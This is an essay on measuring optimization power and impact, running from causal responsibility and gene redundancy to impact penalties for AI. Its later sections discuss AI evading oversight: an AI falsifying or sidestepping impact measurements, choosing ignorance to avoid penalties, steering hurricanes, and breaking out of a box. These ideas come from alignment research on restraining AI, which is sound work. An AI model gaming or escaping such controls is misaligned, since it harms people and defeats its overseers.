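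In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe two fires heading for a house. Fire A burns it down just before fire B would have, and many juries would call fire A the actual cause. Halpern and Pearl test whether the house's burning depends on a fire under contingencies, meaning changes to other facts. If nobody had started fire B, the burning would have depended on fire A. But the same test would also count fire B as a cause, since the burning would have depended on it if nobody had started fire A. They therefore allow only contingencies that don't interfere with the process that was actually at work.

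Halpern later modified the definition so that other factors can be held only at their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on this version. In the toy steerer example, the backup was in fact idle, so we hold it idle and remove the steerer, and the impact of 0.996 reappears. Removing the backup while holding the steerer at work changes nothing.

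When two steerers both act, removing one while holding the other at its actual value still changes nothing, because the other was acting too. The outcome changes only if both are removed. The theory of these cases is still unsettled. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) defines both terms without presupposing any theory of causation, and argues that the two main theories in Halpern and Pearl's tradition violate a principle they ought to respect.

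If a backup would take over when an optimizer is removed, holding the backup idle is a good way to measure the optimizer's impact, at least for someone who knows the backup exists. The same method works equally well for a bomb when a second bomb would have gone off had the first one failed. It therefore corrects cases where a strong optimizer appears to have no impact, but not cases where something has a large impact with little optimization power.

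### Dividing the credit

Causation is usually all or nothing, but redundancy seems to be a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the *degree of responsibility* as

1 ÷ (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other facts one would have to change before the result depended on the cause in question. In a 6–5 election each vote for the winner is decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. In an 11–0 election five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide it, so each voter has degree 1/6. At 1,001–0 the figure is 1/501. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

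Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. Likewise, the steerer gets 1/2 and its idle backup gets 0. The 1/2 depends on a judgment about which contingencies are reasonable. If we may imagine the backup still doing nothing when the steerer is gone, then no fact has to change to make the outcome depend on the steerer, and the steerer gets 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest excluding the corresponding contingency for Billy, since it contradicts the assumption that Billy never misses.

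Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* is an agent's average degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible. Suppose that in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman who has it bears all the responsibility for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame can stay high for an agent that doesn't know about its backup. A steerer that thinks there is a 1% chance of a backup has a degree of blame of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.995, whether or not the backup exists.

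Neither measure depends on whether a cause aims at its effect. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, so a bomb that flattens a city has a responsibility of 1 for the destruction if no other bomb was in reserve.

Another approach is to divide up the optimization power itself. Hitting the top four of 1,024 outcomes is worth 8 bits. Taking the steerer or its backup away separately costs nothing, so removing them one at a time credits them with 0 and 0. Removing them together costs 8 bits, but doesn't settle how to divide them. The *Shapley value*, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, does. It is

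φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ], summed over all groups S that leave out i.

Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the size of group S, and v(S) is what that group achieves by itself. If the contributors arrive one at a time, the formula gives the amount each adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order. With two machines there are two orders. In each, the first machine to arrive adds 8 bits and the other adds 0, so each machine averages 4 bits.

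The table compares the steerer and its backup with two steerers that act at the same time, and with two machines that, like Alice and Bob, can hit the target only together.

| Arrangement | Bits lost by removing one | Bits lost by removing both | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerer and idle backup | 0 and 0 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 1/2 and 0 |
| Two steerers, both acting | 0 and 0 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
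| Two machines that need each other | 8 and 8 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 1 and 1 |

Removing one machine at a time undercounts in the first two rows and overcounts in the last, where the losses add up to 16 bits. The Shapley values always add up to 8 bits, but they are the same in every row. They also shrink as the number of backups grows. A steerer with 99 idle copies gets 0.08 bits, which is hardly a better measure of its skill than zero, because it steers exactly as it did alone.

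The Shapley value above gives an idle backup half the credit, which looks odd. This results from defining v(S) as what a group could achieve. If v(S) is instead what a group contributed to the actual run, the backup contributed nothing, and the split is 8 and 0.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove a theorem that bears on this choice. They study a creator who can reach the same result in several ways, each drawing on other people's work differently. They impose Shapley's four conditions:

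- The credits add up to the total value.
- Contributors who never add anything get nothing.
- Interchangeable contributors get equal credit.
- The credits for two results add up when the results are combined.

Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that only the Shapley value of the route actually taken meets all four, so credit cannot depend on the routes nobody took. As they point out, the theorem still allows counterfactuals to be used in defining the values, and the 4-and-4 split uses them there. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the choice between that split and 8 and 0, which depends on how v is defined.

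Fair credit can also be a bad incentive. Suppose the creator can either work alone to produce a result worth 0.01, or produce one worth 1 that depends entirely on someone else's work. The fair credit is 0.01 for the first result and 0 for the second, so a creator who wants credit will choose the one worth a hundred times less.

Credit can be divided the same way within a single system. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats the actions in one run of an AI agent as the contributors and estimates what each added by replacing sets of actions and comparing the results. It replaces sets because single replacements can miss an action's contribution. For example, if an agent picks up two keys to the same door, leaving only one of them behind would change nothing.

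### Genes that cover for each other

Biologists face this problem when they remove a gene to find out what it does. Many human genes have a *paralogue*, a gene descended from the same ancestral gene, which may do the same job. Genes don't steer anything, but they can provide the same kind of redundancy for a cell's survival. *A next-generation dual guide CRISPR system for genetic interaction library screening* reports that disabling either CNOT7 or its paralogue CNOT8 had little or no effect on cell growth, while disabling both reduced it significantly.

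Thompson, Ranzani and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial CRISPR screen identifies fitness effects of gene paralogues*, looked for such pairs by using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to disrupt 1,191 pairs of genes in two lines of skin cancer cells and one line of non-cancerous retinal cells. They also disrupted each gene by itself, then let the cells grow for 28 days. Cells harmed by a disruption become rarer, so the team measured the harm by counting cells. A pair was a hit if disrupting both genes did significantly more harm than expected from the two separate effects. They excluded pairs in which disrupting one gene alone was lethal, since those could produce false hits.

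This left 105 pairs, of which 72 were paralogues. Nine pairs, all paralogues, were hits in all three cell lines. Thompson and colleagues then retested eight hits with a different method and confirmed all eight in two of the cell lines and seven in the third.

Redundancy was still uncommon in the screen. Only 11% of its 645 pairs of paralogues were hits, even though the pairs were chosen because worms or flies have a single version of the gene and die without it. Cells in a dish may not need the other pairs, or those pairs may have further backups that were not removed in the screen.

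*Z-scores outperform similar methods for analyzing CRISPR paralog synthetic lethality screens* (2025) states that such buffering makes these gene families invisible to screens that remove one gene at a time. Removing genes jointly solves this, but someone has to guess which ones to remove together. The roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes form about 200 million pairs and more than a trillion triples. Thompson and colleagues used evolutionary history and cancer data to choose 1,191 pairs to test. With an unfamiliar machine, there may be no similar record of which other machines could take over.

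The effect of removing a gene can depend on which other genes are active, as with FAM50A and FAM50B. Thompson and colleagues found that about 4% of the tumors they checked had lost the activity of FAM50B, which is active throughout normal tissue. In 275 cancer cell lines, those with little or no FAM50B activity depended significantly more on FAM50A. A drug that blocked FAM50A might therefore harm such tumors and largely spare healthy cells, where FAM50B would compensate.

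## Convergence under disturbance as the sign of a target

One can leave a system in place, disturb whatever it acts on, and watch whether the disturbance lasts, rather than removing the system as biologists remove a gene. If someone opens a window in a heated room for a minute, the room soon returns to its old temperature. This suggests that something steers the temperature, and one can infer this without naming a goal first.

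The test doesn't depend on what would have happened without the system, so a standby such as the champion behind the Go player should not affect the result. This holds as long as nobody asks which part of the world is steering.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way.

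One example is a short program that computes the square root of 2 by finding the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts from a guess and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers this value. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421, because each step depends only on the current guess. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this.

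The basin is narrower than Flint suggests. The essay says that any number will do as a first guess, but with the step size in its code, a guess of −1 leads to −1.41421, which also makes the expression zero. A guess of 100 makes each step overshoot by more than the last, until the numbers become too large for the computer.

The same definition covers a crew building a house in a sealed chamber that contains food, materials and a blueprint. If someone knocks down a few walls at night, the crew rebuilds them the next day.

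Two other examples fail the definition in different ways. If someone moves one of the balls rolling around a billiard table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. If someone nudges a satellite, it stays in its new orbit. So a disturbance can shrink, persist or grow. In the doubling map, for example, it doubles at each step.

In the doubling map, mixing always turns a bunched set of runs into an even spread. This can look like convergence because the distribution settles down, but the individual runs move apart. The even spread is also not a small target, because it covers the whole range.

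Flint's definition applies to the whole system, including both the engine that optimizes and the object it optimizes, because the two cannot always be separated. A tree, for example, grows toward its full size even after someone cuts it off at the base, but no part of it optimizes the rest. Its DNA is not a separate engine, since every cell has a copy and a strand does nothing without the cell around it. When Filan asks whether a liver is an optimizer, Flint replies that one might as well ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

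This answer is good for trees but less satisfying for machines. Flint accepts that a robot moving a vase is easy to divide into engine and object, because the process would continue even if the vase's position changed a lot, but not if a few of the robot's wires were cut. Somebody who wanted to stop the vase from moving would need to know that the robot is the part to switch off.

### Freezing the suspected optimizer

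J. Bostock, who writes on the forum LessWrong, proposed a way to locate the optimizer by comparing three runs of the same system:

- In the first run, nobody disturbs anything. Call the final value of the variable of interest w.
- In the second, someone slightly changes one variable at the start, and everything responds. Call the final value x.
- In the third, someone makes the same change, but the suspected optimizer repeats exactly what it did in the first run. Call the final value y.

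If the suspect was responsible for removing the disturbance, the disturbance should survive better when the suspect's behavior is frozen. The score is

−ln | (x − w) ÷ (y − w) |,

which is positive if the suspect's response shrinks the disturbance, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the disturbance larger.

Bostock first tries this on a thermostat set to 25°, in a room that starts at 35°. At each step the thermostat reads how far the room was above 25° one step earlier, and the room cools by k times the previous reading. With k at 0.01, a responding thermostat removes about 1% of any disturbance per step, so about 1/25,000 of it is left after 1,000 steps. A frozen thermostat cools the disturbed room exactly as it cools the undisturbed one, so the gap between them never closes. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore about −10.1, a score of 10.1. Doubling k to 0.02 roughly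 doubles the score, to about 20.6.

The size of the disturbance doesn't matter in this model. Even huge swings in the weather don't matter, because they affect all three runs equally. For the same reason, noise did not change the gap between two runs of the doubling map.

The score does not reflect steady progress toward a target when it is measured from a single starting point and the system has limited power, as real thermostats do. Suppose a thermostat can change the temperature by at most 1° per minute and eases off only within 1° of its setting. In ten minutes at full power, it cools a room from 45° to 35°. A room that started at 45.1° would also have cooled by 10°, so the 0.1° gap remains and the thermostat scores zero.

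Bostock's remedy is to add up the effect, measured as 1 minus the ratio, over many starting temperatures. From 5° to 45°, the total is 19.96. It is close to 20 because in ten minutes the thermostat can bring any room between 15° and 35°, a 20° range, to about 25°. At half the power, the total is 9.98.

The score also distinguishes a system that converges from a part that makes it converge. Bostock took Lorenz's three-variable weather model, with settings at which everything settles to rest, and disturbed the second variable with the first either frozen or free to respond. The disturbance died away in both cases, but more slowly when the first variable was free, because that variable passed some of the disturbance back. The first variable therefore scored below zero, although every run ended in the same place. With chaotic settings, the scores fluctuated wildly and mostly drifted below zero,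 as one would expect of a variable that amplifies disturbances.

### Two thermostats

If the room has two thermostats, each with a strength of 0.01 and always on, they act together like a single thermostat with a strength of 0.02. Freezing one leaves the other to remove the disturbance at half the speed, so each scores 20.6 − 10.1, or about 10.5. The score does better here than the removal test, which would find that neither thermostat matters much, because taking one out would change the room's final temperature by only about 0.0004°.

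A standby backup brings back the redundancy problem. Suppose the second thermostat acts only when the first one fails to correct the temperature. Freezing the first activates the second, which removes the disturbance just as fast. The two disturbed runs end up almost the same, so the first thermostat scores close to zero. Any remaining score comes from the backup's delay. If the backup takes 100 steps to detect the failure, the first thermostat scores about 1.

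The result depends on how the backup detects a failure. A frozen thermostat still sends commands, but they are wrong. If the backup checks only whether the first thermostat is sending commands, the backup stays idle and the first thermostat keeps its full score.

| Arrangement | Score of the first | Score of the second | Score if both are frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thermostat | 10.1 | none | none |
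| Two, both always acting | 10.5 | 10.5 | 20.6 |
| Standby that checks the room | near 0 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Standby that checks for a signal | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 |

Holding the backup idle while freezing the first thermostat would restore the score of 10.1 in the third row, as it restored the toy steerer's impact. But that again requires knowing that the backup exists. Flint's approach avoids the problem by judging the room and both thermostats together, but it doesn't identify which thermostat is controlling the temperature.

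### A ball in a bowl

A ball in a bowl also converges, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside and rolls back after a push. Freezing the bowl's pushes doesn't exclude this case either. If the bowl gave a displaced ball the same pushes as an undisturbed one, the displaced ball would stay off to one side. The bowl therefore gets a positive score, as the thermostat does.

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley counts as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot that tries to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. *Defining optimization* likewise counts systems like the ball alone as optimizers, but calls them "boring" and treats agents as the more interesting class.

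*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) defines a goal more precisely, as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. An *attractor* is a set of states that a system tends toward, and a system far from equilibrium needs a continuous supply of energy to stay where it is. The bottom of a bowl is not a goal for a ball, because the ball needs no energy to stay there. A heated room in winter does need energy to stay warm, because it cools when the boiler stops.

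This excludes the ball but not other simple systems, such as a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. The water rises until it flows out as fast as it flows in, and if someone adds a bucket of water, the level gradually returns to where it was. A continuous flow maintains that level, though few people would say the bathtub has a goal.

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, studied attractors in Lenia, a simulated grid in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1 that changes according to the values around it. Some patterns keep their shape while gliding across the grid. The researchers hid regions of the grid, so that nearby cells updated without information from them, and launched four such patterns in 360 directions in each of ten environments. Three of the patterns tended to turn away from the hidden regions, though nobody had designed them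 to. The fourth usually died on meeting one.

The team then hid small patches inside the patterns themselves. Patterns that recovered returned to their usual form, but often with a new heading. Large turns happened only after long recoveries in which the shape was badly distorted. Cool and colleagues take this to mean that keeping its form is the pattern's more fundamental goal. A simpler description is that disturbances to the shape die out while disturbances to the heading last. A patch on the right side makes a pattern turn left, which explains much of the avoidance. The researchers leave open whether the shape of a basin of attraction is enough to measure goal-directedness.

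A thermostat and a bowl also differ in how easily someone can change the target. Turning a dial resets the thermostat, but moving the lowest point of a bowl means reshaping it. Flint calls this property *retargetability*. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball to the highest point instead. But a system that is easy to retarget is also easy to retarget by accident. If someone bumps the dial, the room will converge just as reliably on the wrong temperature.

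### Rubble, death and disorder

A bomb leaves many different cities in the same ruined state. Moving a parked truck before the explosion doesn't save any buildings, so the outcome seems robust to disturbance.

Requiring a small target helps exclude explosions. Rubble is a broad outcome, so an explosion takes the bricks from a small set of arrangements to a large one. A brick that starts in a different place also lands in a different place, so individual disturbances don't disappear. A further test is to disturb the result. A bomb acts only once, so a house rebuilt after the explosion stays up, whereas a thermostat would correct the temperature if someone heated the room again. This test doesn't exclude processes that keep going, such as erosion.

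Death and disorder are harder cases because systems move toward them from almost any starting point and keep doing so. Everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays into a uniform gas. Flint answers that such a gas accounts for nearly all the possible arrangements of the chamber's atoms, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin, and reaching it counts as almost no bits of optimization power.

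Researchers tested these ideas in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The researchers call a pattern *robust* for a property, within a set of surroundings, if starting it in any of those surroundings eventually gives the board that property. An "eater", for example, destroys small moving patterns called gliders that hit it in the right place, and then returns to its original form. They compare it to a ball in a valley, which rolls back to the bottom after a push.

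The researchers also listed death among their examples. A reader objected that there are too many ways to be dead or disordered for either to count as a small target. One of the researchers replied that they had meant a single state, the completely empty board. That target is as small as possible, and the board returns to it whenever someone adds a few scattered cells that can't survive.

But a lone live cell that appears far from any finite pattern dies at the next step and leaves the pattern as it was. Every finite pattern is therefore robust to this kind of disturbance, and the researchers withdrew the example because a definition that admits every pattern is not interesting. Most patterns survive few other disturbances. Another reader noted that changing almost any cell usually destroys a pattern, and that nobody then knew of one that could recover whichever single cell was changed.

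So requiring a small target excludes death and disorder, but whether a target is small depends on how one lists the possible states. A metal bar that is hot at one end gradually reaches an even temperature. Even profiles are a tiny fraction of all possible temperature profiles, so the bar looks like a strong optimizer. But if one lists the possible motions of its atoms instead, nearly all of them look even from outside, and the bar no longer looks like an optimizer. A reader of Flint's essay points out that one could also add any number of dummy variables that always return to zero, which enlarges the basin without enlarging the target. The printer's score rose in the same way with the number of digits it had room for.

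Whether a system converges also depends on the choice of target. One engineer who read the essay noted that a satellite in low orbit does converge if the target is burnt wreckage on the ground, because drag eventually brings it down. The thrusters that keep it in orbit then count as a disturbance.

Even with sensible lists and targets, many mindless processes qualify as optimizing systems. Flint agreed that a galaxy being drawn into a black hole is one, and conceded that the definition doesn't yet identify agency. In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the definition leaves out learning, the ability of an agent to steer toward an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that condition, Kosoy says, the category of "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. Kosoy also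 notes that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a disturbance that leaves a system in its basin is equivalent to starting it from another point there.

The definition also leaves out some optimizers. A program that finds the best answer by solving an equation in a single step has no running guess to overwrite. A reader who raised this case thought it odd for a definition of optimization to depend on time, since maximizing a quantity is a problem that does not involve time.

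### What feedback holds constant

The thermostat was easy to interpret because its dial shows the target. In general, someone who sees a system recover from disturbances still has to work out what it is recovering toward, and the obvious answer can be wrong.

Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, discusses the Watt governor, a device that regulates steam engines. Two heavy balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. When it speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close a valve, so less steam enters. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve. The engine settles at a slightly lower speed when it has more work to do, although textbooks usually say that the governor keeps the speed constant. The speed must drop because it determines the angle of the arms, which sets the valve. At the same speed, the valve would let in the same amount of steam, and the engine could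 not drive an extra loom.

Bostock's thermostat has the same limitation. Suppose the room loses 0.05° per step through a window. With a strength of 0.01, the thermostat fully replaces that heat only when the room is 5° below the setting, so the room settles at 20° instead of 25°. With a strength of 0.02, it settles at 22.5°. The loss affects all three runs equally, so the scores remain 10.1 and 20.6. The score measures how strongly the thermostat resists changes in temperature, but not whether it keeps the room at 25°.

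Weinberger sees the governor's main achievement as matching the supply of steam to the load. When someone connects another loom, the speed hardly changes, but the steam increases by as much as the extra work requires. With the governor frozen, the speed would keep falling and the steam would stay the same. The governor would therefore score positively on speed and negatively on steam, because it reduces the disturbance to the speed by passing it on to the steam. A researcher who measured only the steam would conclude that the governor amplifies disturbances.

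If an operator used other means to fix the engine's speed, which is the quantity the governor regulates, the governor would stop working. Its arms would stop moving and the steam would no longer follow the load. Weinberger concludes that control can require people not to intervene on certain variables. So in the freezing test, it matters whether one freezes the regulator or the quantity it regulates.

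Some devices do return a quantity to a fixed value. A car's cruise control adds up past errors in speed and keeps adjusting the engine until the error is gone, even on a hill. To do this, it must track the desired speed and the car's deviation from it. Weinberger argues that such a device has a setpoint of its own, while the governor's "desired speed" is only a convenience in the equations. This distinction is useful because it gives someone who opens the device something specific to look for.

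Living bodies are more like the governor than people often assume. *Homeostasis*, the process by which organisms keep quantities such as temperature and blood pressure within a range, does not hold them at fixed values. Both vary between sleep and waking and with physical activity, and insulin can rise before a meal. Someone who disturbed a person's blood pressure during sleep and watched it recover would infer a different target from someone who did the same during a run.

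## Choosing which differences count: coarse-graining

The size of an impact, like the verdict on the cooling metal bar, depends on how detailed the description is. At the level of molecules, every act changes the whole world. As Arbital points out, even twitching a thumb slightly alters the forces on atoms across the galaxy. The changes are far larger in the atmosphere, where chaos amplifies them until practically every air molecule is in a different place than it would otherwise have been.

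A measure that counts how many things an act affects therefore gives every act the same score, the maximum. This matters most when people use the measure to restrain an AI. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is how well it does its task, R is its impact and μ is the weight given to impact. If R is the same for every act, subtracting it changes no comparison, and the AI chooses exactly as it would without a penalty.

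Arbital warns that this failure might appear only late. While an AI has a crude model of the world, in which most acts affect only a few things, the penalty works and the AI seems careful. Once it learns enough physics to see that every act affects everything, the penalty no longer affects its choices, and by then the AI might be too capable to shut down.

### Chaotic permissiveness

Measuring how far things move doesn't solve the problem. Arbital considers defining impact as the total distance between where atoms end up and where they would have been if the AI had done nothing. But in a chaotic atmosphere, a fan eventually moves air molecules about as far as a deliberately created hurricane does. The result is *chaotic permissiveness*: since the AI disturbs the weather whatever it does, it might as well send the weather where it wants, for example by steering a hurricane or striking a target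 with lightning.

In Daniel Filan's test case for this problem, an AI has to cool a data center. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or cause an ice age, which would cool it more efficiently. Normal cooling and the ice age displace the air molecules equally, so a penalty on displacement either stops the AI from doing anything or permits the ice age.

Average temperature distinguishes the two, because an ice age lowers a continent's average by several degrees while normal cooling leaves it almost unchanged. Describing a system by averages instead of individual molecules is an example of *coarse-graining*, which means grouping detailed states into classes and ignoring differences within each class.

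### Millions of measurements

Stuart Armstrong proposed a general way to do this in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012). In his example, an AI writes the code for a second AI, which will make up to a thousand paperclips. The code travels along a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The baseline is the world in which the code is erased.

Comparing the probabilities of fully detailed worlds doesn't work, because each world either contains the second AI or doesn't. It therefore has a probability of almost zero on one side of the comparison, and even a harmless AI gets the maximum score. Armstrong's solution is to take a huge number of measurements that have little to do with paperclips, such as the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through each city and the ticket prices of traveling circuses. Worlds with similar readings go into one class, W, and the impact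 is

Σ | P(W | code sent) − P(W | code erased) |, summed over all classes W.

This is twice the total variation distance between the two distributions. The individual measurements needn't matter to anyone. Armstrong hopes that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. He admits that an AI might in theory avoid disturbing them, or might falsify the readings, but it would gain little by trying because its reward stops growing at a thousand paperclips.

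Armstrong and Levinstein developed the idea further, using a world in which the AI was never turned on as the baseline. Their examples of variables include the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and they want millions or billions of them. Even 270 yes-or-no variables would define more classes than there are atoms in the observable universe. The definitions can be rough. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal arrives on a particular wire. If the exchange disappeared, the wire would carry something else, which would still count as a difference.

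Variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use, have to be left out. The whole area's electricity use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Armstrong and Levinstein also concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to any value, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains control.

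Their penalty replaces Armstrong's sum with a maximum:

R = max over classes W of | P(W | AI on) − P(W | AI off) |.

This change weakens the measure. Suppose that without the AI, the world is equally likely to end up in any of a million classes, and the AI moves it into a million entirely different classes, also equally likely. No class's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is only 0.000001, although the total variation distance is 1. R would therefore be close to zero for a disaster that could leave the world in any of a million ruined states. The formula does detect an AI that makes one particular class likely. Taking the maximum over sets of classes, rather than single classes, would fix the problem, because it gives the total variation distance again.

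Armstrong also suggested ignoring which worlds are which and comparing only the shapes of the two distributions, reasoning that a powerful AI would concentrate the probability on a few outcomes. This would detect the toy steerer, which narrows 1,024 outcomes to four, but it would miss the disaster with a million ruined states, because that distribution has the same shape as the original.

### Estimate first, then subtract

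*The mathematics of reduced impact* specifies that the AI should estimate the probability of a class with the second AI, estimate it again without the second AI, and then subtract, rather than estimate the difference directly.

Suppose a hurricane hits a certain town in 5% of years. The AI cannot predict how the second AI would affect the weather, so it estimates a 5% chance with or without the second AI, and the difference is 0. Now suppose it instead considers every possible exact state of the atmosphere, works out whether the hurricane comes with and without the second AI, and averages the absolute differences. In each state the difference is either 0 or 1. If the second AI's effect on the weather amounts to a fresh random draw, the two outcomes differ in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of states, so the average difference is 0.095. The AI can tell that this number is large without knowing where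 any hurricane goes.

Estimating first gives the distributional impact, and averaging the differences gives the pathwise impact. Armstrong's instruction therefore excludes the effects of butterflies.

Armstrong and Levinstein apply this to an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They don't think the choice of breakfast should count as high impact, since many minor things could have swung the election. An AI that couldn't foresee the vote would estimate the same chance of an Alice victory with either breakfast.

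They note that an AI's limited ability to predict chaotic events helps separate its small, accidental effects from its large, deliberate ones. This is right, because a controller that can't read any of the relevant digits in the doubling map can't steer it. But an AI can foresee an effect without aiming for it. An AI that foresees the result and serves apricots only because the voter likes them has the same distributional impact as one that is trying to get Alice elected. Filan also doubts that tipping close elections should count as low impact, since an AI allowed to settle many close decisions could have a large influence on the world.

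Another of their measures reverses the order. It treats an AI as low impact if nobody could later tell that it had existed, as with a 19th-century Londoner who left no trace. In its simplest form, the penalty is

R = E′ | P(g | AI on) − P(g | AI off) |.

Here g is a future event, P is the probability an ideal reasoner would give it, and E′ is the AI's own expectation. Because the subtraction happens inside the expectation, the butterfly problem can return. If an ideal reasoner could trace a transistor's effects through the weather, the AI would expect a large difference without knowing what the difference was.

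Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that an ideal reasoner might always detect the AI. They suggest revealing a random sample of the future's data to the reasoner and recording how large the sample must be before the odds reach ten to one for or against the AI's presence. A small sample would be enough to detect an AI that transforms the world. The required sample size, as they define it, rises as the AI's traces get fainter, so a penalty would have to use something like its inverse.

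### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the butterfly effect

In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that a coarse-grained penalty would make an AI deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale. The AI would use it to cancel butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the AI can always choose to do nothing. If its reward for the task lies between 0 and 1, it has no reason to accept a penalty above 1. The designers then need a measure that penalizes massive nanotechnology by at least 1 and some useful acts by less than their reward.

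Yudkowsky answered that "Physics is just not that stable." Even the currents in an AI's circuits have effects that spread and grow. In his example, someone asks an AI in a sealed box whether a certain program ever halts, and it displays "YES". Seeing the word makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this, breaks out, and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

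Christiano replied that the sneeze barely changes the hurricane's probability. Suppose that changing any one of a million small events flips whether the hurricane happens, just as changing one number in the long list from odd to even flips whether the total is odd or even. Someone who is 99.99% sure about each event separately must still give the hurricane a probability of 50%, correct to more than 80 decimal places, and learning that one event has flipped leaves that probability at 50%.

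Yudkowsky means pathwise impact, since the sneeze does prevent the hurricane in that run, while Christiano means distributional impact, calculated from the AI's beliefs. An AI with Christiano's penalty would act on the hurricane only if it could foresee the sneeze's effect, which would take nearly perfect information about nearly all the other events. Christiano calls this outlandish for any realistic chaotic system, which seems right for hurricanes months away.

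But some large side effects are much easier to predict. Another participant proposed a question whose answer proves a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new energy technology. The AI foresees this and aims to prevent it, but refusing to answer would show people how important the answer is. Yudkowsky agreed that one predictable effect is enough, and gave the example of an answer that leads a researcher to break up with a partner, after which the AI goes to great lengths to reunite them.

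These effects do change probabilities, so Christiano's argument about chaos doesn't cover them. He proposed counting only what happens outside the box during the next hour. After thirty minutes the operators would destroy everything in the box except the answer, and they would read the answer only when the hour was over, so the penalty would not count the answer's consequences. Yudkowsky asked how this differed from giving the AI a goal that ends after an hour and then blowing up the computer.

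Christiano described the setup as a formal version of "stay in the box", meant only to show that butterfly effects are no objection to it. He doubted that Armstrong's more ambitious aim, an AI that does useful tasks with little impact, was possible. He is right about butterfly effects, but a smarter AI can predict more of its side effects, so its measured impact can rise even if it does exactly the same things.

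### Harm to unknown victims

Arbital raises the concern that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the world with somebody's knowledge of it. In its example, an AI might be allowed to release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

We can know how many people an action will hurt without knowing which people. Suppose a poison will kill 10 people at random in a city of a million. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 1 in 100,000, so a measure that looks at each resident separately would give a score near zero. But the number of poisonings goes from 0 to 10, so a measure with a class for each possible number would give the maximum score. Armstrong's rule therefore doesn't excuse the poisoner, as long as the measure includes the number of poisonings.

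A slightly different choice of what to count makes the measured impact of the deaths nearly zero. If the measure records only total deaths, and the city normally has about 10,000 a year, give or take 100, then 10 more deaths shift the distribution by a tenth of its standard deviation. The total variation distance is only about 0.04.

Comparing averages avoids this, because the expected number of deaths rises by 10 however much the total varies. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a measure of this kind, based on how much the expected score under any of a large collection of rules for scoring worlds depends on whether the AI was turned on. Under a rule that subtracts a point for each death, the difference would be 10. But this measure, too, covers only the interests represented in the collection.

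Using averages also gives the AI a reason to avoid finding things out. Suppose a chemical is equally likely to raise a city's deaths by 10 or to lower them by 10. Before any test, the expected number of deaths is the same whether or not the AI releases it, so releasing it carries no penalty under that rule. After a test reveals which effect it has, releasing it would carry a penalty of 10 points either way. An AI with a reason to release the chemical would do better not to test it. Arbital's worry is therefore justified, though the problem is more that the AI can choose how much to know than that the victims are unknown.

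### Twelve hurricanes and four coasts

Filan's other weather test case is harder than the ice age. The AI again has to cool a data center, and anything it does moves hurricanes around without changing their total number much. If it cools the building normally, the storms happen to hit land where nobody lives. It could instead send hurricanes to industrial countries to stop those countries from emitting the greenhouse gases that make the building harder to cool.

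Suppose a season has 12 hurricanes, each equally likely to hit any of 4 coasts, so the expected number is 3 per coast. Normal cooling changes which storms go where, but the AI can't foresee how, so it still expects 3 on each coast. Alternatively, the AI could send all 12 to one coast.

| What the classes record | Normal cooling, compared with doing nothing | All 12 storms sent to one coast, compared with doing nothing |
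|---|---|---|
| Final position of every air molecule | maximal difference | maximal difference |
| Total number of storms | no difference | no difference |
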